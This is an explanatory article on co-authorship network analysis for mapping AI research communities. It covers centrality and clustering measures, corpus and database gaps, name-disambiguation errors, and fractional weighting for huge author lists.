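# Co-authorship network analysis: mapping who drives an AI research community

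## What a co-authorship map is and where the method came from

A co-authorship network is a graph of people who write research papers together. Each author is a point, or node, and a line, or link, joins any two authors who have written a paper together. Analysts build these networks from bibliographic databases, usually one field at a time, to find out who drives the field, meaning which researchers, universities or countries lead its work and hold it together. In *Mapping the Landscape of AI-Driven Human Resource Management*, Maghsoudi, Kamrani Shahri and colleagues (2023) set out first to learn who the most influential authors in their field were.

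The method uses an author's position in the co-authorship network as a stand-in for their influence in the field, because databases record who wrote which paper with whom but no database records influence directly.

Co-authorship analyses all follow much the same order. The analyst chooses a set of papers (the corpus), typically with a keyword search over some span of years, and then decides which name records belong to the same person. Software links every pair of co-authors on each paper and gives each node (an author) a score for its position, known generally as a centrality score. Finally, the analyst interprets the scores.

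*Co-authorship network analysis in health research* (Fonseca, Sampaio and colleagues, 2016) applies all of these steps to a small case. Fonseca and colleagues searched for work on chikungunya vaccines published from 2010 to 2014 and found 129 papers. They used the authors' affiliations to draw a network of 38 countries. France had the most partner countries, with 26, followed by Spain with 21 and the United States with 15, although the United States had published more papers than France. India and Singapore had also published more than Spain but ranked below it. Fonseca and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that research in those two countries was more nationally oriented. That may well be right, but the network shows only that the two countries had few partners.

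### A network of nine authors

The vocabulary is easier to learn on a network small enough to check by hand. Suppose nine authors, A to I, have written five papers.

| Paper | Authors | Links it adds |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | A, B, C, D | A–B, A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D, C–D |
| P2 | A, B | none (A–B is already there) |
| P3 | D, E | D–E |
| P4 | E, F, G | E–F, E–G, F–G |
| P5 | H, I | H–I |

The right-hand column lists the whole network, which has 11 links among nine nodes. These links leave out how many papers each pair wrote. A and B wrote two papers together and C and D wrote only one, but each pair has a single link, so an analyst who cares about the difference needs to weight the links. Franceschet (2010), in *Collaboration in computer science*, points out a similar loss. When three authors are all linked to one another, as E, F and G are, the network alone doesn't show whether they wrote one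 paper together or three papers in pairs.

A path is a chain of links from one node to another. A can reach F through D and E, and no shorter path exists, so the distance between A and F is three links. A cannot reach H, so that pair has no finite distance, and analysts normally leave such pairs out of averages. Of the 36 pairs in the network, 22 have a path between them, with a mean distance of 1.77 and a maximum of three.

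A component is a set of nodes that can all reach one another but can reach no other nodes. This network has two, one containing A to G and the other H and I. The larger holds seven of the nine authors, or 78%. In large collaboration networks, one component is usually much larger than the rest, and network researchers call it the giant component.

Density is the share of possible links that exist. A network of n authors has n(n − 1)/2 possible links. Nine authors have 36, so with 11 actual links the density is 11/36, or about 0.31. Real fields are far less dense. Franceschet's network of computer science has 688,642 authors and 2,283,764 links, so roughly one possible link in 100,000 exists. The number of possible links grows with the square of the number of authors, while nobody's list of co-authors grows that fast. Low density in a big network therefore mostly reflects its size, and comparing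 the densities of a large map and a small one is a poor way to tell which field collaborates more.

Clustering measures how often two co-authors of the same person are also co-authors of each other. The usual formula is

C = 3 × (number of triangles) / (number of connected triples),

where a triangle is three authors with all three links among them, and a connected triple is one author together with two of that author's co-authors. Each triangle contains three such triples, one centred on each corner, hence the factor of three. The nine-author network has five triangles and 20 triples, which gives C = 15/20 = 0.75. That looks like a sociable group of people who introduce their colleagues to one another. In fact every one of the triangles came from a single paper, four of them from P1 and one from P4.

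A community is a group of nodes with more links among themselves than to the rest of the network. A, B, C and D have six links among themselves and one to the outside; E, F and G have three among themselves and one to the outside. In a network this small, a reader can see the two communities and the link D–E that forms a bridge between them. With thousands of authors, an algorithm has to find the groups.

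### From the Erdős number to large databases

The idea began as a joke among mathematicians. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who travelled constantly and wrote papers with whoever hosted him, published at least 1,400 papers with more than 500 co-authors. A mathematician's Erdős number is their distance from Erdős in the co-authorship network. Erdős has 0, his co-authors have 1, their other co-authors have 2, and so on. If D in the small network were Erdős, then A, B, C and E would have 1, F and G would have 2, and H and I would have no Erdős number.

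According to Franceschet, the Erdős number first appeared in print in 1969, in a brief note by the mathematician Casper Goffman, who reported that his own had recently dropped from 7 to 3. The Erdös Number Project, a website at Oakland University in Michigan, has since collected the data systematically. Finite Erdős numbers go up to 13, but the average is below 5 and almost all are under 8. A paper published in 2015, long after Erdős's death, gave him his 512th co-author.

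An author can publish many papers and still have no place in this network. Lucien Godeaux, the fifth most published mathematician in one count, wrote 644 papers, 643 of them alone, and has no finite Erdős number.

The physicist Mark Newman published the first measurements of large collaboration networks in 2000, in *The structure of scientific collaboration networks* and, at greater length, in *Who is the best connected scientist?* He wanted a social network big enough for statistics. Sociologists had traditionally built theirs from interviews and questionnaires, which seldom covered more than a few hundred people. Respondents also disagreed on what counted as a friend, with some schoolchildren naming every one of their hundreds of schoolmates and others only one or two. Film databases covered half a million actors, but two people can appear in the same film and hardly meet. Newman argued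 that co-authors mostly do know one another, and the record of who they are is public and precise.

He used papers from 1995 to 1999 in four databases: MEDLINE for biomedicine, the Los Alamos e-Print Archive for physics, SPIRES for high-energy physics, and NCSTRL, a collection of computer science preprints. He kept the period short because older records were patchy and a network changes as people enter and leave a profession.

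| Database | Authors | Co-authors per author | Share in largest component | Mean distance | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEDLINE | 1,520,251 | 18.1 | 92.6% | 4.6 | 0.066 |
| Los Alamos | 52,909 | 9.7 | 85.4% | 5.9 | 0.43 |
| SPIRES | 56,627 | 173 | 88.7% | 4.0 | 0.726 |
| NCSTRL | 11,994 | 3.59 | 57.2% | 9.7 | 0.496 |

Most scientists in each field belonged to one component, with short chains of co-authors between them. Newman thought this was a good sign for science, since news of a discovery would not have far to travel. He inferred this from the length of the chains without observing how news spread, and later interpretations of these maps rely on the same inference.

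The clustering figures need caution, as the nine-author network suggests. Any paper with three authors produces a triangle, and Newman reports that a random model that includes this effect reproduces only about half of the clustering in his data. The other half must have a social origin, such as a shared institution or a colleague who makes introductions. Long author lists can also link people who may not know each other well. One paper in SPIRES listed 1,681 authors, and Newman doubted that anybody could know 173 colleagues well.

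Computer science, the field closest to AI, differs from the other fields in the table. Only 57.2% of its authors were in the largest component, the average chain was 9.7 links long, and the longest was 31. (The 57.2% is the midpoint of 53% and 61%, the shares Newman got from two ways of matching authors' names.) Newman suspected that computer scientists looked this scattered because the database, NCSTRL, held preprints from only about 160 participating institutions. When a paper is missing, its links are missing too, which breaks some chains and lengthens others.

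Franceschet's later figures support that suspicion. They come from DBLP, a far more complete bibliography of computer science, and put 85% of authors in the largest component, with a mean distance of 6.41 and a maximum of 23. The comparison is imperfect because Franceschet used every paper from 1936 to 2008, which gave links decades to accumulate, and left out authors who had never collaborated, about 6% of the total. Including them would lower the 85% to about 80%. The gap between the two sets of figures is still large, and probably comes more from the choice of papers than from any change in how computer scientists work.

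### Several best connected scientists

In Newman's study, different astrophysicists ranked first on different measures. A. C. Fabian had written the most papers (112), F. Frontera had the most co-authors (360), and C. Kouveliotou lay on the largest number of shortest paths between other people. Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, had only 31 co-authors but the smallest average distance to everybody else when links were weighted by the strength of each collaboration. In high-energy theory, D. Youm ranked fifth out of some eight thousand authors on the same weighted measure with only three co-authors, because all three were very well connected.

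These are different achievements, and we can't tell from the network which of them amounts to driving a field. Newman described the count of shortest paths as an indicator of "who are the most influential people in the network", arguing that such people control the flow of information between others. But he had no separate evidence of influence to check it against, and left it to knowledgeable readers to decide whether the top-ranked people were pivotal.

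His own judgement of the names also partly influenced his choice of measure. When he first ranked scientists by average distance without weights, experimentalists took all the top places, and he wrote that the results were not sensible. He had good reason to think so, since members of a huge experimental team may never have met, and he then introduced weights to allow for that. Even so, this was an early case of testing a ranking by whether the right people came out on top.

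### Kinds of node, and who uses the maps

The nodes in a co-authorship map can be authors, institutions or countries. Roytburg and Miller (2025) used authors in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* to find out how separately researchers who seek technical guarantees about AI systems work from those who start from ethical commitments. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) uses countries, and links two countries in a given year if their researchers wrote a paper together. Institutions can be linked in the same way. Maghsoudi and colleagues used authors, institutions and countries, and added keywords. The links in a keyword network join terms that occur in the same paper, so it maps topics rather than collaborators.

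The earliest practical users were people looking for an expert. *The Hidden Web* (Kautz, Selman and Shah, 1997) described ReferralWeb, a project that built models of social networks from web data so that a user could find a specialist who was reliable and likely to reply. In a co-authorship network, the shortest path between two researchers serves as a chain of introductions. The map doesn't need to be very accurate for this use, because a wrong link wastes only one introduction.

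Funders and governments also use co-authorship maps. Fonseca and colleagues write that in health research the maps can help to guide funding strategies, evaluate research programmes and find gaps in knowledge. They cite a study of Brazilian work on six neglected tropical diseases that identified organisations that could link research groups, to help plan control programmes. In AI, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public observatory for policymakers that displays collaboration between countries and between institutions. Its *OpenAlex Methodological note* explains that the data come from OpenAlex, an open bibliographic database, and that each shared paper counts once for each pair of countries or institutions. OpenAlex has authors' affiliations for only about 51% of its AI publications, so the OECD warns that its collaboration figures may be too low.

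## Which papers and which people are on the map

The choice of papers and the matching of names to people fix the nodes of the network, and every later score depends on them.

### Choosing the papers

Analysts of AI research usually build a corpus by searching a database for keywords, collecting everything published in a list of conferences or journals, or selecting papers by a database's existing subject labels.

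For *A bibliometric analysis of studies on artificial intelligence in neuroscience*, Tekin and Dener (2025) searched Web of Science, a commercial citation database, for papers on the topic "neuroscience" that also mentioned "artificial intelligence" or "AI". They found 1,208 documents by 4,076 authors. Anyone with access to the database can repeat the search, but it misses relevant papers that use other terms. A team that trains a neural network on brain scans and refers to the method only as "deep learning" is absent from the corpus, along with all its co-authorship links. Maghsoudi and colleagues' map of AI in human resource management also depends on its search terms.

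A list of venues avoids that problem. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) took 13 leading conferences from CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments by their conference papers. After removing workshop papers, short papers and posters, they had 106,622 papers from 2000 to 2024. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) covers 60,406 long papers from seven conferences between 2014 and 2024. Most AI researchers would recognise these venues as central to the field, but a person who publishes mainly in journals or at workshops is missing or looks marginal. The conference calendar also affects the data, and Li and colleagues attributed one subfield's decline in 2012 to conferences that did not take place that year.

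The OECD's observatory uses subject labels to identify AI papers. Hung (2025) explains in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* that a paper counts as AI if OpenAlex has tagged it with "AI" or "machine learning". A paper on computer vision or speech recognition is included only if it also has one of those two tags. Hung prefers this to keywords because the definition stays constant as terminology changes, and accepts that it leaves out some applied work.

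In a 2021 comparison cited by Hung, Liu and colleagues found that different search strategies produced AI corpora of substantially different size and composition, and that no definition of the field was generally accepted. Any ranking of "the leading AI researchers" therefore applies only to the corpus it is based on.

### A map drawn from twelve papers

A corpus can also be too small to support a network. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Lean Startup Methodology* (Omidmand, Dorri and colleagues, 2025) maps research that combines AI with the lean startup method, in which a new company tests cheap early versions of a product on customers. A search of Scopus, another commercial database, returned 1,437 records. Limits on language and subject area reduced these to 983, and keeping only journal articles and reviews left 343. Excluding other formats loses many papers in a subject close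 to computer science, where researchers publish much of their work at conferences. Limiting the years left 296, screening titles and abstracts left 22, and reading the full texts left 12.

Twelve papers by mostly different people can only produce separate clusters, each the author list of one paper. Of the 18 authors with at least ten citations, only Patrick Brecht and Carsten Hahn have more than one paper, and they wrote both of theirs together. The four most cited authors, with 74 citations each, wrote the same paper together. Omidmand and colleagues conclude from this pattern that "breakthrough contributions emerge from intensive small-team collaboration", but the top of their table reflects that one successful paper.

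Omidmand and colleagues also describe the field's authorship as fragmented. It may be, but a dozen papers from a tightly knit field could look just as scattered if the filters removed the papers that connected them. They present their study as a baseline for a young field. The scarcity of papers is useful to know, but finding it doesn't require a network.

### Conferences, preprints and affiliations

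Even a well-chosen corpus can only include papers that are in the database. This matters more in AI than in most sciences, because AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences and often post it first on arXiv, a free online archive of preprints.

Scopus has gaps in its coverage of major AI conferences. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) looked for ten top conferences in a July 2024 copy of Scopus and found seven. It found no match for ECCV (computer vision), WWW (the web) or NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, and had to substitute others. A co-authorship network built from that copy would lack every link that exists only through a NeurIPS paper.

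The evidence for Web of Science is less direct. Omidmand and colleagues chose Scopus partly because it covers computer science more broadly than Web of Science does. The ten outlets with the most papers in Tekin and Dener's corpus are all journals, although a corpus about neuroscience would lean towards journals anyway.

OpenAlex is free and very large, but it has gaps. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) found that Scopus had more papers from top-tier journals in 39 of 43 fields. Miura (2025), an OpenAlex user, reported on its community forum in November that about 24% of arXiv's computer science papers were missing, while coverage of most other preprint servers exceeded 98%. This is one person's count, but arXiv is the most important archive for AI.

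*Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* (2026) reports that OpenAlex often omitted or muddled the names of computer science conferences and journals. The study addressed this by matching OpenAlex with DBLP, the computer science bibliography that Franceschet used. It paired records with the same year, the same surnames in the same order, and nearly the same title, and found 3,720,575 matches. DBLP supplied a reliable list of papers, while OpenAlex supplied affiliations and citations. Li and colleagues combined the two databases in a similar way.

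Maps of institutions also need authors' affiliations, and coverage of these varies widely between conferences. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a database of AI conference papers that records institutions for 99.96% of papers at AAAI, a general AI conference, and 74% at NeurIPS. It does so for only 35% at ACL, the main conference on language processing, and 17% at the robotics conference ICRA. The study excludes ICRA from its institution rankings because it requires more than 50% coverage, though by its own figures this rule should exclude ACL too. Without such a rule, a university strong in robotics would look weak because many of its papers had no recorded institution.

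### Work that never becomes a paper

Some contributions to AI are in no bibliographic database. If a researcher works out how to train a leading model and their employer keeps the method secret, the researcher has no node on the map. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* notes in passing that some key AI companies do not publish directly at AI conferences. Hung suggests that America's falling share of AI publications may partly reflect researchers moving to company laboratories, whose output is less likely to reach OpenAlex. Hung also cites work by Jurowetzki and colleagues, who found that deep learning specialists and highly cited researchers were the most likely to move, so the map may tend to lose people who would have ranked high on it.

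It is hard to say how much company research is missing from the map. Li and colleagues found that collaboration with industry had shrunk in machine learning, while companies still strongly drove research on the web and information retrieval. Fewer joint papers could mean that companies publish less, or that they publish just as much without university partners. This is probably the most serious gap in a map of who drives AI research, because cleaning the data cannot fill it.

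Co-authorship maps also miss much of the work on software, because many people who maintain the programming libraries behind machine learning never co-author a paper about them. Research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, often appears as blog posts on company websites or on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. A map limited to published papers, such as Roytburg and Miller's, leaves out those posts.

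Language models cause a different problem because they make papers quicker to write. If an established team uses them to write twice as many papers, it adds no new links, just as P2 added none to the nine-author network, but it raises its link weights and the paper counts that many studies use to rank authors. A rising count alone isn't enough to tell how much of the increase comes from language models. At the 13 conferences in Li and colleagues' corpus, publication accelerated after 2015, years before language models could draft a paper.

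An author can also seem hugely prolific because many people share the same name. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (She, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2011 "Y. Wang", a name shared by hundreds of people, came out as the most prolific author in the scientific literature, with 11 papers a day.

### Two people called Wang Wei

Author disambiguation means deciding which name records belong to the same person. It can fail by combining several people into one record, called a false merge or lumping, or by spreading one person over several records, called a false split or splitting.

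International databases are especially likely to merge different people with Chinese names. The names 王伟, 王威 and 王维 are written differently in Chinese, but all three become "Wang Wei" in Pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters. About 100 family names cover some 87% of China's population, according to She and colleagues, and Chinese people usually have no middle name to tell them apart.

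Suppose A and F in the nine-author network are both called Wang Wei. A wrote P1 with B, C and D, and P2 with B. F wrote P4 with E and G. A and F have never worked together, but the database combines them into one record. That record has three papers, more than anyone else's, and five co-authors (B, C, D, E and G). D, who actually has the most co-authors, has four.

The merge also creates a false route between the two groups. The real shortest path from B to G has three links and runs through D and E, who wrote the only paper that connects the groups. On the faulty map, the shortest path has two links and runs through Wang Wei instead.

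| Measure | A and F separate | A and F merged |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 9 | 8 |
| Links | 11 | 11 |
| Density | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Mean co-authors per author | 2.44 | 2.75 |
| Mean distance | 1.77 | 1.31 |
| Clustering | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Most co-authors | D (4) | "Wang Wei" (5) |

If the second Wang Wei had been H instead of F, the merge would have connected the whole network by joining H and I to everyone else.

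A false split removes a real link between groups, whereas a false merge adds one that doesn't exist. If D signed P1 with one version of a name and P3 with another, and the database treated these as two people, the map would lose the connection between the groups. Cappelli, Colavizza and Peroni (2026), in *A precision-driven evaluation protocol for author name disambiguation*, point out that the usual accuracy scores for disambiguation systems do not explicitly distinguish the two errors, although the difference matters a great deal on a co-authorship map.

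### The classic test

Newman knew that the names in his databases did not always identify authors correctly. He counted authors in two ways, first matching them by surname and first initial and then by surname and all initials, and assumed that the true number lay in between. Most of his results differed by only a few per cent between the two methods. Later researchers cited this to justify relying on initials in their own work.

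Kim and Diesner (2015), in *Distortive Effects of Initial-Based Name Disambiguation on Measurements of Large-Scale Coauthorship Networks*, tested the assumption. They took 30,667 articles from 2012 out of Web of Science, covering biology, computer science, nanoscience, neuroscience, physics and the interdisciplinary journal *PNAS*. For each dataset they built a reference version by comparing full names, co-authors, affiliations and email addresses, and they checked doubtful cases by hand. On the most ambiguous names this version scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 means perfect grouping. They then rebuilt every network with initials alone and compared the results. These are the figures for computer science:

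| Measure | Reference | All initials | First initial only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 15,932 | 14,744 | 12,646 |
| Papers per author | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.52 |
| Co-authors per author | 4.19 | 4.53 | 5.24 |
| Share in largest component | 9.95% | 36.93% | 47.21% |
| Mean distance | 11.66 | 7.34 | 5.32 |
| Clustering | 0.794 | 0.673 | 0.415 |

Newman's bounds did not hold in any of the six datasets. The reference number of authors was higher than both counts based on initials, because merges far outnumbered splits. Merged records make a field look smaller, more productive and better connected than it is. Density also rose in every dataset, while clustering fell, because a merged record joins two sets of co-authors who have mostly never worked together.

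Mean distance dropped everywhere except in biology, where it rose from 2.36 to between 7.00 and 9.49. The real biology network consisted of thousands of small pieces, the largest with under 1% of the authors. Merges joined many of those pieces, and the average then included long chains between previously unconnected people.

The rankings were distorted most. Of the 60 authors in the six datasets' top tens for number of papers, only 25 stayed in their top ten when names were reduced to surname and all initials, and only 5 when names were reduced to surname and first initial. For number of co-authors, the figures were 27 and 6. In computer science, Xuelong Li stayed in the top ten for papers, but as "Li, X. L." with 18 papers instead of 13, because the record included five papers by three other people.

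These errors fell mostly on authors with Asian surnames, who made up 32% of the computer science dataset but about 85% of the authors whom initials misidentified. Identifying people by initials works much better for some naming traditions than for others. Any ranking that relies on it will therefore misplace Asian researchers more often, sometimes by crediting them with other people's work and sometimes by merging their work into someone else's record.

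Kim and Diesner used a single year of articles from leading journals, so their exact percentages may not apply to many years of AI conference papers. They expected the distortion to grow with dataset size.

### Where merges do the most harm

Velden, Haque and Lagoze (2011), in *Resolving Author Name Homonymy to Improve Resolution of Structures in Co-author Networks*, examined which nodes combined different people under one name. They built a network from 29,905 publications in one specialty of physical chemistry, identified authors by surname and initials, and sorted the nodes by how they connected to their own group and to others. They then checked 571 of the names by hand. Of the nodes with hardly any links outside their group, 98% represented one real person, compared with 32% of the best-connected hubs that linked many groups and 22.5% of smaller nodes with links spread across many groups.

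This is the Wang Wei case on a large scale. A merged record collects links from unrelated groups, so a search for bridges tends to turn it up. After Velden and colleagues separated the names, the largest component fell from 93.7% of authors to 76.4%. A simplified map of close collaboration between research groups shrank from 326 groups to 181, and the share of those groups with Asian affiliations fell from 43% to 19%. The first version could have led a reader to conclude that Asian laboratories collaborate unusually densely.

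### A top ten from 2025

Tekin and Dener's author table lists people by surname and initial. These are its first and last columns, with the number of papers between them:

| Author | Papers | Affiliation listed |
|---|---|---|
| Wang Y | 13 | University of Technology Sydney |
| Wang X | 10 | University of Alberta |
| Zhang Y | 8 | Beijing Jiaotong University |
| Botvinick M | 7 | Hunan University |
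| Chen J | 7 | North Carolina State University |
| Chen X | 7 | University of Michigan |
| Li J | 7 | Fujian University of Technology |
| Li Y | 7 | Fujian University of Technology |
| Liu X | 7 | Southeast University |
| Wang J | 7 | Central University of Finance and Economics |

Nine of the ten entries combine a very common Chinese surname with one initial. Tekin and Dener write that Wang Y has made a substantial contribution to the field. A productive researcher called Y. Wang may well work in Sydney, but we can't tell from the table how many of the 13 papers are theirs. Given Kim and Diesner's results, it is safest to assume that several of these rows mix papers by different people.

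M. Botvinick is a rare name, so the seven papers probably do belong to one person, but the affiliation looks wrong. Matthew Botvinick, the well-known neuroscientist, worked for years at Google DeepMind in London, and a co-author's university may have ended up in his row. The study's table of countries also lists 1,213 articles for the United States, although the whole corpus has only 1,208. The software probably counted each appearance of an American author separately, so a paper with four American authors counted four times.

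### Separating people with the same name

Full names help, but two people can share one. She et al. tested a method for telling such people apart on 65,241 papers from Chinese physics journals, using names in Chinese characters and then the same names in Pinyin. The conversion alone reduced the number of distinct names from 81,177 to 68,601.

The method compares papers that carry the same name and assigns them to one person if any of four conditions holds:

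- the papers share another co-author;
- the affiliations are similar;
- the titles, abstracts and keywords are very similar;
- one paper cites the other.

Shared co-authors accounted for most of the names resolved. In the Chinese version, they resolved 15,583 names, affiliations a further 6,327, similar content 246 and citations 137.

Two native speakers then judged 80 pairs of papers. The method rarely merged two people. Its precision, the share of pairs assigned to one person that do belong to one person, was 1.0 with characters and 0.953 with Pinyin. Its recall, the share of true matches that it found, was 0.80 with characters and 0.82 with Pinyin. Two older methods had recall between 0.60 and 0.72.

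The precision figures are encouraging, but on 80 pairs the gap between 1.0 and 0.953 is about two mistakes. The sample also excludes the hardest cases, because she and her colleagues drew it from pairs whose names matched in Chinese characters. It cannot contain a 王伟 and a 王维 who both became "Wang Wei" in Pinyin, so Pinyin probably causes more errors than the test suggests.

Using co-authors as evidence of identity also causes a problem when mapping co-authorship. A researcher who moves to a new university and works with new people may fail all four conditions and become two nodes. Velden and colleagues, whose method relied on shared co-authors and self-citation, found that most of its remaining errors were splits of this sort, and named career moves as one cause. These splits matter because people who move between groups are the ones who connect them.

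### Author records in OpenAlex

Many recent maps identify authors by their OpenAlex identifiers, which an algorithm assigns. In October 2026, Porter (2026), in *What It Costs to Trust a Source*, checked these identifiers against the publication records that 30 universities and other institutions keep for their own staff. OpenAlex had split 35.1% of the matched researchers across more than one identifier. It also had 137,947 identifiers that each had papers from more than 40 institutions, far more than anyone could work at in a career.

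For Dimensions, a rival database, the corresponding figures were 19.6% and 4,166. Porter works for Digital Science, the company that makes Dimensions. The institutions' records may also favour Dimensions slightly, since some institutions collect candidate papers from it and apparently none from OpenAlex. This bias in the records doesn't affect the count of identifiers with more than 40 institutions, which doesn't use them. 28 of the 30 institutions are in mainly English-speaking research systems, so the study provides little evidence about universities in China, where the naming problem is probably worse.

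Other users of OpenAlex have found the same faults. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database, describes author profiles with dozens of affiliations, many of them places where the author has never worked. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, found a record for "Chen, Long" with over 490 works and more than 120 institutions.

That study also suggests that split records have little effect on the network as a whole. It looked for researchers whom OpenAlex had split across identifiers with the same name, and calculated that merging every candidate pair would add at most 123 links to a network of 83,035, or 0.15%. However, the network left out weak links, and the check could not find people who had published under different versions of their name. A split can also greatly affect an individual researcher, who may drop out of a top ten because half their co-authors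 are listed under another record.

The best long-term remedy is ORCID, a free identifier that researchers register for themselves and attach to their papers. But many researchers have no ORCID record or an incomplete one. In the meantime, an analyst can check the leading names by hand. This catches merges far better than splits, because an author whose papers are scattered over three identifiers may not rank high enough to be checked.

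## What a shared paper says about two authors

A link on the map needs interpreting even when the map covers the right papers and every name is matched to the right person. On most maps, a link means only that two people have signed at least one paper together. They may have shared an office for ten years or never spoken.

### From a list of papers to a network

A co-authorship network starts as a table with a row for each author and a column for each paper. A cell holds 1 if the author signed the paper and 0 if not. In the nine-author network, A's row has a 1 under P1 and P2, and D's has a 1 under P1 and P3. To link two authors, software compares their rows and counts the columns where both have a 1. A and B have two such columns, A and D have one, and A and E have none. If δ(i,k) stands for the cell of author i and paper k, the count is

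full weight of i–j = Σ δ(i,k) × δ(j,k), summed over all papers k.

Two authors are linked if they have written at least one paper together. The network doesn't include the papers themselves, but each one produces a group of authors who are all linked to one another.

Linking every pair of co-authors on a paper is enough to push clustering towards 1. Within a single paper, everyone is a co-author of everyone else, so every connected triple belongs to a triangle and the clustering coefficient C is exactly 1. Only people who have worked with more than one team can lower it. In the nine-author network, five of the 20 triples are open, three centred on D and two on E, because D and E wrote the paper that joins the two groups.

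Suppose 20 newcomers publish one paper together and never work with A to I. Their paper adds 1,140 triangles and 3,420 triples, and C jumps from 0.75 to 3,435/3,440, or 0.999, even though nobody has introduced two of their co-authors to each other. Papers with many authors could also have raised the clustering that Maghsoudi and colleagues report for AI in human resource management.

Clustering can also be low where papers have several authors. In Newman's biomedical data, the average paper had 3.75 authors, but clustering was only 0.066. He suggested that this might be because biomedical laboratories have one principal investigator supervising many students, postdocs and technicians on separate projects. A supervisor who writes 20 papers, each with a different student, is the centre of 190 triples but part of no triangles.

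Merged names probably account for some of it too, because they lower clustering. The most prolific author in the same data was "T. Suzuki", with 1,697 papers in five years, or about one a day.

### Full and fractional weights

Full counting gives a link one point for every shared paper, however many other people signed it. Newman thought that two people who write a paper alone probably know each other better than two people on a long author list. He therefore gave each shared paper a weight of 1/(n − 1), where n is its number of authors:

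fractional weight of i–j = Σ 1/(n − 1), summed over the papers that i and j share.

The formula assumes that each author on an n-author paper divides their time equally among their n − 1 co-authors. Single-author papers must be left out because they create no links and would make the formula divide by zero.

| Links | Shared papers | Full weight | Fractional weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | P1, P2 | 2 | 1/3 + 1 = 1.33 |
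| A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D, C–D | P1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| D–E | P3 | 1 | 1 |
| E–F, E–G, F–G | P4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| H–I | P5 | 1 | 1 |

The fractional weights have a convenient property. On each paper an author has n − 1 links worth 1/(n − 1) apiece, which come to 1. An author's weights therefore add up to the number of papers they have co-authored. A's are 1.33 + 0.33 + 0.33 = 2, for P1 and P2. Under full counting the sum depends heavily on the size of the teams:

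| Author | Co-authored papers | Co-authors | Sum of full weights | Sum of fractional weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| F, G | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| H, I | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

C wrote one paper and E wrote two. Full counting gives them the same total because C's paper had more authors, while fractional counting gives them different totals.

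Weighting the ties also makes a single partnership easier to judge. The strongest tie in Newman's high-energy theory data, between H. Lu and C. N. Pope, had a weight of 34. Lu had 73 papers, so Lu's weights could add up to 73 at most. Pope accounted for nearly half of that total, which is good evidence of a close working partnership.

The assumption of equal time is weaker for an ordinary team. C and D may have spent three years on P1 while D and E wrote P3 in two weeks, but D–E still gets three times the weight of C–D. Newman called the rule a rough approximation and used it because he had no other data on how scientists divided their time.

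Nor does the formula split the credit for a paper. Everybody on a paper, however long its author list, adds a full 1 to their total. (Fractional credit for institutions, which divides the paper itself, is a different calculation.)

### Author lists in the thousands

The number of links a paper creates grows with the square of its number of authors. A paper with n authors creates n(n − 1)/2 links, so two authors make one link, ten make 45 and 1,000 make 499,500.

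Some AI papers now have even longer author lists. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on a family of its language models, had 3,295 authors in July 2025, according to Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers*. Linking every pair of authors produces 5,426,865 links, more than twice the 2,283,764 in Franceschet's entire computer science network. If a map included both, most of its links would come from this one report.

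*Gemini 2.5* describes a collaboration of "over 3000 individuals across Google, including researchers, engineers, and operations staff", whose work ranged from basic research to infrastructure and safety. Most pairs of people on its author list probably never worked together directly.

Fractional weights solve part of the problem. Each link from the Gemini report has a weight of 1/3,294, or about 0.0003. Shravya Shetty and Dale Webster are both listed on that report and on *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (Sellergren, Mahvar and colleagues, 2026), which describes Google's models for medicine and lists about 40 people. The pair has a weight of 2 under full counting, the same as A and B, but about 0.02 under fractional counting, compared with 1.33 for A and B. Nearly all of that 0.02 comes from the MedGemma report because its author list is shorter.

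But weighting the links doesn't change a plain count of co-authors, because even a link with a tiny weight adds one to the count. Everyone on the Gemini list has at least 3,294 co-authors. The astrophysicist with the most in Newman's data, F. Frontera, had 360. If a map ranks AI researchers by their number of co-authors, the people listed on one Google report could fill the first three thousand places.

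An analyst can avoid this by excluding papers with more than, say, 100 authors. That protects the ranking but removes anyone who has only written papers above the limit, some of which describe the most important systems in the field. The limit is also arbitrary, so a study that uses one should show how its top names change when the limit changes.

### Names given, bought and left out

Not everyone on an author list did the research. Honorary authorship means listing someone whose contribution did not earn it, such as a department head or a friend. To discourage this, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors set four conditions for authorship. Ponomariov and Boardman (2016), in *What is co-authorship?*, quote them in full. An author should have:

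- made a substantial contribution to the design of the work or to its data;
- drafted the paper or revised it critically;
- approved the final version;
- agreed to answer for the accuracy and integrity of the work.

Anyone who fails even one of these conditions should get an acknowledgement instead of authorship. Ponomariov and Boardman point out that outsiders can hardly check whether an author meets the conditions, and they know of no systematic attempt to do so. They also admit that they have become authors by contributing resources.

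A co-authorship link doesn't show how much a supervisor who signs every paper from their laboratory contributed. Some of these supervisors choose the problem, design the experiments and rewrite the draft, while others only find the money and read the abstract. Under the medical editors' conditions, the second group should not be authors, and some writers in medical journals have proposed calling mentors "guarantors" instead.

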